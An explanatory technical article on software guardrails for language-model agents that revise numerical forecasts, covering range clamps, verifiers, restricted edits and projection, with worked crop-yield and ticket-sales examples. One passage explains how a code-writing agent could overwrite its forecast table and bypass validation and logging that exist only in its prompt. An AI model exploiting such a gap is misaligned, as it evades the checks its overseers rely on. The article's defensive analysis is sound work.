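# Guardrails for LLM agents that revise numerical forecasts: range clamps, verifier overrides and capped self-correction loops

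## How language-model agents revise numerical forecasts

A numerical forecast usually comes from a statistical or machine-learning model that uses past values of a quantity, such as weekly crop yields or daily ticket sales, to predict future ones. Some forecasting systems now add a language-model agent, which is a large language model that can run software tools and act on the results. The agent compares the forecast with other information and changes it if the two disagree. The original number is the baseline forecast, the new number is the revised forecast, and the change from the first to the second is the correction. Language models make arithmetic errors and sometimes reason their way to bad numbers, so developers add guardrails, which are rules in ordinary software that limit, flag or replace the agent's output.

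Revising a forecast is worthwhile when the forecasting model lacks important information. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the travel company Trip.com, where an agent revises forecasts of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. For the Spring Festival holiday of February 2026, the baseline model, which used only the sales series, forecast 842 to 1,449 sales a day (in rescaled units), similar to ordinary days. The agent looked up the same holiday in 2025, found sales of 347 to 523 a day, and replaced the baseline with that year's daily figures.

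Human planners have long revised numerical forecasts, a practice forecasters call judgmental adjustment. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the most common approach in supply-chain companies, where a computer system produces the first forecast and demand planners then adjust it, ostensibly for exceptional circumstances. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a synthesis of surveys in which around 40% of responses reported statistical forecasts adjusted by judgment. Some builders of agents borrow this approach. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) presents a system in which the forecasting model stays fixed and a language model supplies an adjustment that is added to the baseline forecast. The language model first labels the expected effect of each outside factor, such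 as a promotion, on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward, and then chooses the numerical adjustment.

Systems also differ in how the language model edits the forecast. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, tested three methods: the model reads the baseline as text and writes out a new series, writes and runs code that alters the series, or picks from a fixed set of functions. On their real-world data, no method beat a plain average of the baseline and the language model's own forecast, which is some evidence that editing a forecast well is difficult.

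### Error measures and percentiles

One can judge a correction by comparing the forecast error before and after it. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. Every miss is 1, so the MAE is 1. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, which is also 1 here.

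If sales in one of those months jump from 10 to 20 and the forecast stays the same, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the RMSE triples to 3, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. This difference has some practical importance for guardrails, because a rule that only stops a rare, very bad correction may barely change the MAE but still clearly lower the RMSE.

Both measures depend on the scale of the series. An error of 15 kg is small for a farm that picks 2,000 kg a week but large for one that picks 30 kg. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which removes the scale by dividing the MAE by the average absolute error that a naive forecast ("next period will equal this one") would have made on the historical data. If past sales also alternated between 10 and 12, the naive forecast missed by 2 every time,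 so the constant forecast of 11, which misses by 1, has a MASE of 0.5.

A MASE below 1 means the error was smaller than the naive method's. A MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean the forecasts were poor, because the numerator may come from forecasts several steps ahead, while the denominator always uses one-step-ahead forecasts. Long off-seasons also raise MASE, because the naive forecast is exactly right in every week that repeats a zero, which shrinks the denominator.

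Many guardrails base their limits on percentiles of past data. The 99th percentile, or P99, is the value below which 99% of past observations fall, and P01 is the value below which 1% fall. Out of 1,000 past week-to-week changes, about ten lie above P99 and about ten below P01. About 100 lie above P90 and about 100 below P10, so a limit at P90 triggers far more often than one at P99.

### The loop of reasoning and tool calls

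*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way of running a language-model agent. The model writes a "thought", which is reasoning in plain language, and then an action, such as a call to a tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result, called the "observation", to the text that the model receives on its next turn. A thought only adds to this text, giving the model more to work from. In the original question-answering experiments, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A forecasting agent uses the same loop with tools that retrieve past data, test the baseline forecast against it and compute a correction.

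### The yield agent

*Agent-Based Post-Hoc Correction of Agricultural Yield Forecasts* (Beddows, Durrant and Leontidis, 2026) describes the fullest published example of such an agent with its guardrails. The system corrects crop-yield forecasts for growers with only a few years of weekly records. The work started from an error that any grower would spot. A machine-learning model trained on strawberry yields sometimes forecast a burst of fruit before the season had begun or after it had ended, and nothing in the model prevented this.

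Beddows and colleagues tested the agent on two crops. The strawberry records come from Angus Soft Fruits, a large commercial supplier, and cover 123 plots on 16 farms in Scotland and England, with weather data added for each farm's location. The researchers used the 2020 to 2022 records for training and the 2023 records for testing. They report evaluating 80 plots, though their timing figures cover 43. The corn data are public US Department of Agriculture figures for the cumulative percentage of the crop harvested in 38 states over the same years. The researchers subtracted each week's figure from the next to get a weekly rate, so the corn "yield" is the pace of the harvest, not a tonnage. Both series climb from zero to a peak and fall back to zero, and much of the agent's logic depends on that shape.

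The forecasts look two weeks ahead. To forecast week t, the system can use actual yields only up to week t−2, which reflects what a grower would know at the time. Three models supply the baseline forecasts:

- XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each new tree reduces the errors of the earlier ones;
- Random Forest, which averages the output of many separate trees;
- Moirai2, a general time-series model pre-trained on 36 million other series and applied to the crops without further training.

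The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaVA 13B as the agent (the final number is the parameter count in billions). They included LLaVA, whose training centred on images, to see how much the choice of language model matters. All three can run on a single consumer graphics card and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so results from this system are mainly evidence about small local agents.

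### One forecast, step by step

Before the agent corrects any forecasts, the software stores a profile of each training plot: its average yield, how much the yield fluctuates, when it peaks, and the share of weeks with zero yield. The language model then looks at three sample plots and classifies the dataset as either seasonal, with a real off-season at zero, or continuous. All the test plots advance together one week at a time, so errors already observed on one plot can inform the forecast for another without leaking future data. The agent makes no corrections until at least one actual yield has come in.

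A hypothetical strawberry plot, late in its season, yielded 600, 1,000, 800 and 640 kg in its last four observed weeks. The baseline forecast for two weeks after the last observation is 900 kg, which would mean a recovery in the middle of a decline.

The agent normally starts by running a phase-detection tool on recent yields to diagnose where the plot is in its season. The tool returns a phase estimate (the yield that phase would suggest) and a confidence c between 0 and 1. For seasonal crops, the rules are as follows, where k is the number of zero-yield weeks since the last harvest and n is the number of weeks from the first non-zero yield to the last.

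| Phase | Condition | Phase estimate | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-season | No yield so far | 0 | 0.90 (0.85 if the baseline shows an isolated spike) |
| Early | One non-zero week so far | The larger of the raw forecast and that week's yield | 0.35 |
| Ramping | Yields rising | The raw forecast | 0 |
| Peak | Yields near the seasonal maximum | The raw forecast | 0.40 |
| Declining | Yields falling after the peak | The last yield, projected down at the recent rate of decay | 0.4 + 0.1n, at most 0.85 |
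| Ended | One or more zero weeks after harvest | 0 | 0.75 + 0.05k, at most 0.95 |

The invented plot is declining. Its yield fell from 1,000 kg to 640 kg in two weeks, so the weekly decay rate is (640 / 1,000)^(1/2) = 0.8, and each week's yield is 80% of the previous week's. Two more weeks at that rate give a phase estimate of 640 × 0.8² ≈ 410 kg. With four active weeks, c is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

A bias-learning tool compares recent forecasts with the plot's actual yields. Suppose the forecasts for the last three observed weeks were 1,100, 1,000 and 800 kg, and the yields were 1,000, 800 and 640 kg. All three forecasts were too high. The tool counts this as a bias only if the errors lean consistently one way, meaning that the mean error exceeds 0.3 times the mean absolute error. It then uses the median ratio of actual yield to forecast, here 0.8, as a multiplier, so that one unusual week does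 not determine the correction. If the multiplier is above 1, its excess over 1 halves with each week of zero yield, so a multiplier of 1.4 shrinks to 1.05 after three such weeks. Without this rule, an upward correction learned in July could keep raising forecasts after the season has ended.

The agent can also retrieve the three past plots whose seasons had the most similar shape. It can call a range check, which compares the rise from the last observed yield to the baseline forecast (from 640 to 900, or 41%) with the changes in past plots at the same point in the season. In this example, the rise is unusual but within the tool's limits.

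The agent then calls the tool that computes the correction. The tool works through three tiers in a strict order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the range check has flagged an implausible jump, the tool moves the forecast to the nearest historical limit and ignores all other evidence.
2. If there is no such flag and c is at least 0.5, the tool blends the two numbers: revised forecast = c × phase estimate + (1 − c) × raw forecast.
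3. If neither condition holds, the tool fine-tunes the raw forecast with the learned bias multiplier and with a table of the errors that the baseline model has tended to make at that time of year.

For the invented plot, the blend applies, so the revised forecast is 0.8 × 410 + 0.2 × 900 = 508 kg. Beddows and colleagues deliberately turn off the bias multiplier whenever the blend applies, to avoid correcting twice for what may well be a single error. The multiplier alone would have given 900 × 0.8 = 720 kg, and applying it after the blend would have lowered the forecast to about 406 kg.

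Only the pre-season, declining and ended phases can reach a confidence of 0.5, so the phase estimate has no effect while a crop is growing or at its peak. Any change then must come from the range limit or the fine-tuning. Before the season, a raw forecast of 200 kg blends to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20 kg. This is much better than 200 kg but still too high, because the plants have not flowered, and a later check has to correct the remaining error. For continuous datasets, the phase estimate always equals the raw forecast, so a confident reading of the trend would leave the forecast unchanged and also block the fine-tuning. Neither of the two test crops has a continuous dataset, so the experiments do not test this case.

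The verifier then checks the revised forecast before the system accepts it. It computes the correction ratio R by dividing the revised forecast by the baseline forecast, which for this plot gives 508 / 900 ≈ 0.56. It compares R with percentiles from the training data and applies some absolute limits, including one against positive yields in the off-season, such as the leftover 20 kg. Depending on the result, it lets the value through, logs a warning, or replaces the value.

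Another tool projects the trend of the last three observed yields and tests whether the revised forecast fits both that trend and the phase. The revised forecast of 508 kg passes. If it had failed, the agent could have chosen a new blend weight and rerun the correction, up to twice per forecast.

### Optional checks and forced checks

The language model partly determines which of these steps run. On each pass through the loop, it receives the current forecast and the tool results so far, then outputs a short reason and the next tool to call. Phase detection, bias learning, the search for similar plots, the range check and the trend test run only when the model calls them. In the strawberry forecasts that Beddows and colleagues tallied, the agent left out the range check about a quarter of the time. The verifier, by contrast, runs automatically after every call to the correction tool.

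The limit in the top tier takes priority over every other rule, but it applies only if a tool flags the forecast, and the model may never call that tool. In that case, a wild baseline forecast goes straight to blending or fine-tuning, and the verifier is the first check certain to run on the result. A check that must run every time should therefore be in the code around the agent rather than in a tool the model can choose not to call.

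The language model in this system never writes the yield figure itself. Formulas compute it, and the model's own contribution is the choice of tools and, on a retry, the blend weight. The agent at Trip.com has a freer hand. It decides how large a change to make, as when it multiplied the baseline for the 2026 New Year holiday by 0.60 on the strength of the previous year's sales. The more of the number an agent controls, the more work falls to the guardrails, which come in these types:

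- Restricted edits let the agent change the forecast only through a fixed set of operations.
- A range clamp moves a value that lies outside a plausible range back to a set limit.
- A warning threshold triggers a log entry or an alert and leaves the value unchanged.
- A hard override replaces the agent's value, whatever the agent's reasons.
- A retry cap sets the largest number of times the agent may redo a correction or continue its loop.
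- A fallback supplies the value to use when the software rejects a correction or the agent reaches the retry cap.

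## Limiting the edits an agent can make

A guardrail can act before the agent revises a forecast, by restricting what the agent may change. The yield agent of Beddows and colleagues partly works this way. When it retries a correction, the language model picks a new blend weight. If the weight is between 0 and 1, the result falls between the phase estimate and the baseline forecast, which for the invented strawberry plot means between 410 and 900 kg. No weight in that range could produce 5,000 kg, so no later check has to catch that mistake. The ticket-sales agent at Trip.com chooses the size of its own changes, so its developers restrict it in other ways.

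### A table with one editable column

Liao and colleagues keep the forecast in a table with one row per day and columns for the date, past sales, the baseline forecast and the revised forecast. The agent may edit only the last column, so a planner can always compare the revised forecast with the baseline or go back to it.

The agent has four operations for changing the revised forecast:

- Initialize copies the baseline forecast into the editable column.
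- A range transform multiplies the values across a range of dates, adds to them, or clips them at a limit that the agent picks.
- A point override replaces the values on particular dates.
- A merge applies a list of edits from an earlier planning step.

The merge is for long forecasts with several holidays. Separate runs of the language model each analyze one holiday and propose edits, but cannot change the table directly. Their proposals go through the same checks as any other edit.

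The software validates each edit before it takes effect. It blocks changes to past sales, the baseline and dates outside the forecast period, and it may also reject repeated or conflicting edits. Repeated edits are a problem because multipliers compound. For April 6, 2026, the last day of the Qingming holiday, the baseline was 1,327 (in rescaled units). On the same date in 2025, sales had been 65% of the normal weekday level, so the agent multiplied the baseline by 0.65 to get 863. Repeating that edit would have cut the forecast to 561.

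The agent's instructions also require evidence and a confidence score for every edit. Runs that study a single holiday use a fixed scale: 0.9 if two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak or indirect evidence, and 0.3 if the only basis is a user's instruction. The Qingming edit has a score of 0.7.

A log records the dates, operation, reason, evidence and confidence score of each accepted edit. A planner can use it to trace the Spring Festival override, for example, back to the previous year's sales. However, nothing in the published design makes an edit smaller when its confidence score is low.

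### What the validation leaves open

These rules restrict an edit's date and prohibit duplicates, but they do not limit its size. If the agent had misplaced a decimal point and multiplied the Qingming baseline by 6.5, the revised forecast would have been 8,628. That edit would satisfy every published rule because its date is inside the forecast period and it is not a duplicate. A point override is even less restricted because it can set any value. The agent's step budget would not prevent such an error either, since it takes only one edit.

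The instructions tell the agent to review its log for "implausible impact", but they give no threshold, and the same model that made the mistake has to look for it. Liao and colleagues list user approval of high-impact revisions as future work.

The agent may also be able to change the table without using the approved functions. It works by writing and running code, and the table is an ordinary data object in the environment where that code runs. The rule to edit only through the approved functions appears in the prompt. Unless the software also locks the table or compares it with a saved copy, one line of code could overwrite a column and bypass both the validation and the log.

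### Bounds on the size of an edit

An obvious remedy is to limit the agent's choice of number to a set range. In principle, Amazon's Finny does this. It revises forecasts for product categories and regions using the company's standard operating procedures, which are written rules for planners. Software retrieves the relevant procedures, and a language model combines them with recent growth rates to choose a percentage change. In one example, year-on-year growth is 15% and a procedure calls for caution with seasonal products, so the model applies a 12% adjustment.

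*Finny* (Ravindra, Bajaj and Mehta, 2026) defines the revised forecast as the baseline × (1 + α), where α lies between −1 and 1. A baseline of 8,000 can become anything from 0 to 16,000. This range would prevent a tenfold increase, but the model could still double a forecast or reduce it to zero. The formula also cannot raise a baseline of zero. The paper describes no software check on α, so the range may not be enforced.

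Their results provide little evidence about whether the limit is useful. Across 1,280 forecast periods, Finny's revised forecasts differed from those of human planners by 5.89% on average, with a correlation of 0.993. But Finny and the planners presumably started from the same baseline forecasts, so their forecasts would correlate strongly even if Finny had changed nothing. The paper doesn't give a comparable figure for the unedited baseline or compare the forecasts with actual outcomes. In a separate review of 124 outputs, experts agreed completely with 31.5% and partly with 66.1%. Planners can ask for changes in a chat, and this human review is the clearest safeguard in the published design.

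*Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes much narrower bounds for a language model that tunes a ranking system. In each round, the model can shift one parameter by at most 0.1 in either direction and multiply the strength of a penalty by a factor between 0.5 and 2. These limits are meant to prevent a single error from badly miscalibrating the system, but changes may still add up over several rounds. If the multipliers compound, doubling the penalty in three successive rounds would make it eight times as strong.

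*CTRL* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bounds the numbers that a language model sets, but not the resulting change in the forecast. The system leaves the forecasting model fixed and gives a language model statistics about the forecasting model's past errors, split into trend, seasonal and irregular parts. For the trend and the seasonal part, the language model outputs four numbers each: a scale, a bias, a gate (how aggressively to correct) and a confidence. For the irregular part, it writes a short description, which another model converts into numbers. A small neural network, the decoder, reads this combined control signal and the baseline forecast and outputs a correction, which the software adds to the baseline.

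The system later checks whether new data have drifted from the training data. If the trend or seasonal pattern has moved by more than two standard deviations, the language model adjusts that part of the control signal. It multiplies the scale and the gate by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, adds a shift to the bias, and sets a confidence penalty between 0 and 0.5. The new confidence is the old confidence multiplied by (1 − penalty).

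Finny's formula multiplies the baseline forecast by a factor, so 0.5 turns 1,000 into 500. In CTRL, each factor instead scales an input to the decoder, and the effect on the forecast depends on what the decoder learned in training. Kim and colleagues state no limit on the size of the resulting correction.

The paper's worked example also raises doubts about whether the software enforces the bounds. The trend in the new data had reversed, and the table below shows how the language model adjusted the trend signal. The third column gives the result of applying the published formulas once.

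| Trend signal | Before | Range after one adjustment | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.90 | 0.45 to 1.35 | 0.50 |
| Bias | 0.10 | No stated limit on the shift | −0.50 |
| Gate | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.21 |

The reported gate and confidence are both outside the range, which may be because several adjustments compounded or because the limits exist only in the prompt. Developers who copy this design should enforce the range in code and test it with values just outside the limits.

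The bounded numbers also have little effect on the correction. On a benchmark of hourly electricity-transformer data, Kim and colleagues varied each number across its full range and measured the average change in the correction. The largest change was 0.009, for the trend bias. Removing the written description changed the correction by 0.032, so the most influential part of the control signal is free text, which has no numerical bounds. Setting the whole control signal to zero raised the mean squared error by 5.7%, while switching off the later adjustments raised it by only 1.0%. The software would have to limit the correction itself to guarantee that the forecast never moves by more than, say, 30%.

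### Correction by prompt alone

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tests CorDP, a method that places almost no restrictions on edits. The prompt gives the language model the past data, a text about relevant circumstances and the baseline forecast, and asks it to correct the forecast "wherever necessary". The model rewrites the whole forecast and can change any value by any amount.

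Each baseline here is a probabilistic forecast made up of many possible future paths. In the median version of CorDP, the language model receives the median path 25 times, and its 25 answers form the new forecast. This discards the original spread. If the model returned the median unchanged each time, the new forecast would wrongly suggest complete certainty. In the sample-by-sample version, the model edits 25 different paths once each, so a forecast that needs no correction can keep its spread.

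Ashok and colleagues compared CorDP with direct prompting, where the language model forecasts from scratch. They tested 17 language models on 71 forecasting tasks in which the text is essential. The table shows some of the results with baseline forecasts from Lag-Llama, a pre-trained forecasting model whose own error was 0.382. The error measure covers the whole probabilistic forecast and gives priority to the period that the text affects.

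| Language model | Direct prompting | Median edited | Each sample edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.592 | 0.633 | 0.494 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 | 0.344 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.202 | 0.319 | 0.255 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.130 |

Some form of CorDP had the lowest error for 13 of the 17 models. This count favors CorDP because it uses the best of six combinations (two versions and three baseline forecasters) for each model, chosen after seeing the results. With Lag-Llama as the only baseline forecaster, editing the median beat direct prompting for 8 models, and editing each sample beat it for 11.

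For a team that already has a forecasting model, it is more useful to know whether the edits improve on the baseline. Editing each sample improved the Lag-Llama forecasts with 10 language models, made no difference with one, and made them worse with six, all of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tight restrictions are therefore most useful for small models like these, which include the size that Beddows and colleagues used. Larger models also make mistakes, and sometimes explain an effect correctly but fail to apply it to the numbers.

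In some tasks, the text affects only part of the forecast period, so a model has no clear reason to edit values outside that part. For those values, the baseline from the forecasting model Chronos had an error of 0.115. Sample-by-sample editing by Llama 3 8B raised this to 0.198, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 0.089. Across all 17 models, the error outside the affected period rose for seven and fell for ten. A rule that locked the dates outside that period, much like the date ranges in the ticket-sales agent's edits, would have prevented both the increases and the decreases.

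In other tasks, the prompt states a hard limit on the forecast values, but models don't always follow it. The score for violating these limits fell from 0.204 to zero when GPT-4o edited the Lag-Llama median, but nearly doubled, from 0.487 to 0.924, when Llama 3.2 1B edited the Chronos samples.

### Projection to the nearest permitted value

Projection can enforce such limits by replacing a draft that breaks the rules with the nearest one that satisfies them. Unlike restrictions on the available edits, projection needs a finished draft. It is particularly useful when several numbers must satisfy several rules at once.

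Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, applied it to investment portfolios. A language model divides an investor's money among 16 funds, and the software checks the result against caps on risk, fees and concentration. For a conservative investor, for example, no fund may exceed 25% of the portfolio and no sector may exceed 30%. If a draft breaks any cap, an optimization program searches the permitted portfolios for the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the draft. (It also adds a small penalty for risk, so that the answer does not sit exactly on the limit.)

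The software cannot just cut each number to its cap, because the total must still be 100%. Suppose there are two funds, neither may exceed 60%, and the draft gives them 90% and 10%. Cutting the first fund to 60% leaves a total of 70%. Scaling both up to reach 100% gives about 86% and 14%, which breaks the cap again.

Projection applies both rules at once. Every permitted portfolio has the form (a, 1 − a), with a between 0.4 and 0.6. Its squared distance from the draft is (a − 0.9)² + ((1 − a) − 0.1)² = 2(0.9 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.6. The nearest permitted portfolio is therefore 60% and 40%, at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 from the draft. If the cap were below 50%, the two funds could not add up to 100%, so projection would have no answer and the system would need a fallback.

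Kukreja and colleagues deliberately used prompts that pushed the models towards unbalanced portfolios, for example by expressing a strong preference for technology. They ran 21 test cases with each combination of three language models and three prompting methods, which produced 189 first drafts. Of these, 67% broke at least one cap, and the rate ranged from 48% to 86% depending on the model and method. None of the portfolios broke a cap after projection.

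The median correction distance was only 0.066, but corrections were much larger where the caps were tight. Every draft for a conservative investor broke a cap, and the typical correction distances for these drafts were between 0.22 and 0.46. In one of them, the model put all the money in a single bond fund. The cap was 25% per fund, so the software had to move at least three-quarters of the money.

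Projection ensures that the result obeys the rules, but the nearest permitted answer is not necessarily a good one. Kukreja and colleagues tested compliance but did not measure investment returns. The same method could suit store forecasts that must add up to a regional total. For a single forecast with one permitted range, projection is the same as a range clamp. If the range is 0 to 700 kg, a forecast of 900 kg becomes 700 kg.

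## Clamping a forecast to its historical range

The yield agent's range check is a range clamp that limits changes in yield instead of absolute amounts. It computes the fractional change from the last observed yield to the baseline forecast:

change = (baseline forecast − last yield) / last yield

The tool then finds the P10 and P90 of the changes in past plots at the same point in the season. The forecast passes if its change lies between P10 − 0.5 and P90 + 0.5. If the change is above that range, the tool replaces the forecast with the last yield × (1 + P90), and if it is below, with the last yield × (1 + P10). If there are fewer than three past changes, the forecast passes automatically.

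Suppose the last yield was 100 kg, P10 is −0.30 and P90 is +0.40. The permitted changes run from −0.80 to +0.90, so any forecast from 20 to 190 kg passes. A forecast of 189 kg is unchanged, but one of 191 kg becomes 100 × 1.40 = 140 kg. At the lower end, a forecast of 19 kg becomes 70 kg.

The buffer of 0.5 is necessary because about a fifth of past changes lie outside P10 and P90, so a check without it would reject many ordinary weeks. But the buffer is always half of the last yield, whether the crop is steady or erratic at that time of year. It can also make the lower limit ineffective. If P10 is −0.50, the lower limit is a fall of 100%, which only a negative forecast could breach. The check therefore accepts every low forecast, including zero, at any point in the season when yields often halve.

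### The jump at the limit

In the example, raising the baseline forecast from 189 to 191 kg lowers the result by 49 kg, because the clamp triggers at 190 kg but resets the forecast to 140 kg. A simpler clamp resets the value to the trigger itself. The code in *Let the Agent Steer* does this with the language model's proposals for the ranking system, so a proposed shift of 0.11 becomes 0.10 and a multiplier of 3 becomes 2.

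| Baseline forecast (kg) | Yield agent's clamp | Clamp that resets to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 189 | 189 | 189 |
| 191 | 140 | 190 |
| 400 | 140 | 190 |

The simpler clamp moves an out-of-range forecast to the nearest edge of the permitted range, which always reduces the error if the actual yield is inside that range. The yield agent's clamp can increase the error. If the actual yield is 185 kg, a forecast of 191 kg is off by 6 kg, but resetting it to 140 kg leaves it off by 45 kg.

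The larger reset can still make sense when a forecast is far outside the range. A forecast of 400 kg suggests that the model has failed. If so, its output contains little information, and a high but ordinary value is a better guess than the most extreme value allowed. Of the two reset points, 140 kg is closer to the actual yield whenever that yield is below 165 kg, the halfway mark. The argument is much weaker for a forecast of 191 kg, because exceeding the limit by 2 kg is hardly evidence that the model has failed.

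The jump can also be awkward for a grower. Two neighboring plots with almost identical baselines could get forecasts of 189 and 140 kg, and a small update to the weather data could cut a plot's forecast by a quarter.

Another problem is that a flagged forecast is clamped without using any other evidence. The invented strawberry plot from earlier had a last yield of 640 kg, a phase estimate of 410 kg and a confidence of 0.8. Suppose P90 at that point in the season is +0.10, so the trigger is 640 × 1.6 = 1,024 kg. A baseline of 1,000 kg passes, and blending lowers it to 0.8 × 410 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 528 kg. A baseline of 1,050 kg fails the check and becomes 640 × 1.1 = 704 kg. The worse baseline produces the higher revised forecast, and that forecast exceeds the last yield even though the crop is in decline. Blending the 1,050 kg baseline first would have given 538 kg, which needs no clamp.

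The check also runs before the bias correction, so the final forecast can exceed the limit. With a last yield of 100 kg and a limit of 190 kg, a baseline of 180 kg passes. If the agent has learned a bias multiplier of 1.3, the correction tool can then raise the forecast to 234 kg. The verifier still checks that result, but against different limits. Running the range clamp after the correction would avoid both this problem and the previous one.

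### Zero yields and short histories

The fractional change is undefined when the last observed yield is zero, because the formula divides by that yield. This is a serious gap for a seasonal crop, whose last observed yield is usually zero before and after the season. The false bursts of fruit that prompted the project occur at those times. The range check is least useful against these errors, so the agent uses its phase rules to remove them.

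Beddows and colleagues do not state what their code does with a baseline of zero. If the code skips the check, any forecast passes. If it treats the change as infinitely large, it would reset every forecast of a first harvest to 0 × (1 + P90) = 0.

In *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two language-model agents forecast weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. When the software computes a growth rate, it divides by the earlier count or by 1, whichever is larger. This avoids division by zero, so a rise from 0 to 12 cases counts as growth of 1,200%.

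A minimum denominator of 1 makes sense for cases, which come in whole numbers. For crop yields, the result would depend on the unit. A rise from 0 to 50 kg is growth of 5,000% if calculated in kilograms but 5% if calculated in tonnes (0.05 / 1). A minimum based on the plot, such as 5% of its usual peak yield, would avoid this. For very small yields, a limit in kilograms is probably more sensible than a percentage limit.

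Chae and colleagues also clamp volatility, measured as the median size of the weekly percentage changes over the past eight weeks, to between 0.05 and 0.50. Volatility determines how wide a range the system reports around its forecast. Without changing the central forecast, the clamp prevents a few quiet weeks from producing a falsely precise range.

Short histories also weaken the clamp. The yield agent has only three training seasons, and the check runs only when the tool finds at least three past changes. If it finds two, a forecast of 100 times the last yield can pass. This is most likely at the start and end of the season, when few plots have fruit. Even with three changes, the percentiles are unreliable. If the changes were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, a common interpolation method puts P90 at 0.36, so the largest value largely determines the limit. Pooling many plots gives more comparisons,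 but plots that went through the same cold spring do not provide independent evidence.

The published formula labels the last yield as the previous week's, but the system's newest observation is two weeks old. If P10 and P90 describe changes over one week, the limits are too strict. A plot whose yield grows by 40% a week, the P90 rate in the example, goes from 100 to 196 kg in two weeks, but the tool would cut that forecast to 140 kg. The percentiles should describe changes over the same number of weeks as the forecast.

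Old limits can also be wrong because growing conditions have changed. If the software tracks the season by calendar week, an early spring would make it compare rapid growth with past weeks in which plants had barely started to yield. A new variety with a shorter, steeper season would cause similar errors until the records include enough of its harvests.

The agent sometimes skips the range check, and then none of these limits apply. Beddows and colleagues explain that it leaves the tool out when there are few similar past plots or when the correction seems to be within the expected bounds. In the second case, the language model is guessing whether the correction is within bounds instead of using the tool to calculate it.

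### How often a legitimate value exceeds the past maximum

A simpler design uses the highest past value as the upper limit. Suppose the n past values and the new value are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Ignoring ties, each of the n + 1 values is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new value exceeds the past maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). This is how often the clamp would alter a correct forecast, whatever the crop.

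| Past values (n) | Chance of exceeding the past maximum | Chance of falling outside the past range on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

With three past seasons, as in the yield agent's training data, one legitimate value in four would be a new maximum. In those cases, a clamp at the old maximum would lower even a perfect forecast. A clamp based on so few seasons therefore needs a generous margin, such as the verifier's limit of three times the past maximum.

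An upward trend makes new maximums more common because the older values come from a time when the typical level was lower. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied values that consist of random noise plus a steady rise of c per step. For noise with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the upper side, the chance of a new maximum has an exact formula:

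chance = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−Nc))

N counts the new value as well as the past ones, so N = 4 for three past seasons. If c = 0.5, which is about 0.4 standard deviations of the noise per season, the chance rises from 25% to about 46%. The formula is equivalent to 1 / (1 + e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + e^(−3c)), which for c = 0.5 is 1 / (1 + 0.61 + 0.37 + 0.22). Each past season would add 1 to the denominator if there were no trend, but with this trend last season adds only 0.61 and the season three years ago only 0.22.

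Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Without a trend, the chance of a new maximum falls towards zero as the record grows. With c = 0.5, it never falls below about 39%, because values from very old seasons are very unlikely to exceed the new one. The same applies to new minimums in a declining series.

US corn yields show how large the effect can be. USDA NASS's *Agricultural Statistics Board Briefing* (2026) lists the national average yield for each year from 1996 to 2025, a period in which it rose from 127.1 to 186.5 bushels per acre. In 14 of the 27 years from 1999 to 2025, the yield was higher than in any of the previous three years, compared with about seven expected without a trend. A clamp at the three-year maximum would have cut a perfect forecast for 2025 from 186.5 to 179.3.

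The largest excess was in 2004, when the yield was 12.7% above the maximum of the previous three years, so a limit 15% above that maximum would have allowed every true value. Single farms need wider margins because a national average smooths out local variation.

Limits on week-to-week changes, like the yield agent's, handle this kind of trend better. If every week of the season yields 10% more than it used to, the percentage changes between weeks stay the same. The limits still become outdated if the shape or timing of the season changes.

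### Limits from past forecast errors

Another approach is to base the range on the forecasting model's past errors. If the baseline has rarely missed by more than 200 kg, a correction of 500 kg should have a good reason behind it. Conformal prediction builds such ranges so that they contain the actual value with a stated frequency, called the coverage. It works with any forecasting model and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

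The basic version, split conformal prediction, compares past forecasts, which must cover periods that the model did not see in training, with the actual values. It then sorts the m absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, it picks the error in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, then adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast.

Suppose a plot's nine past errors are 20, 35, 50, 60, 80, 110, 150, 200 and 260 kg. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the margin is the largest error, 260 kg. A baseline forecast of 900 kg then has a range of 640 to 1,160 kg. If the agent revised that forecast to 508 kg, a clamp would raise it to 640 kg.

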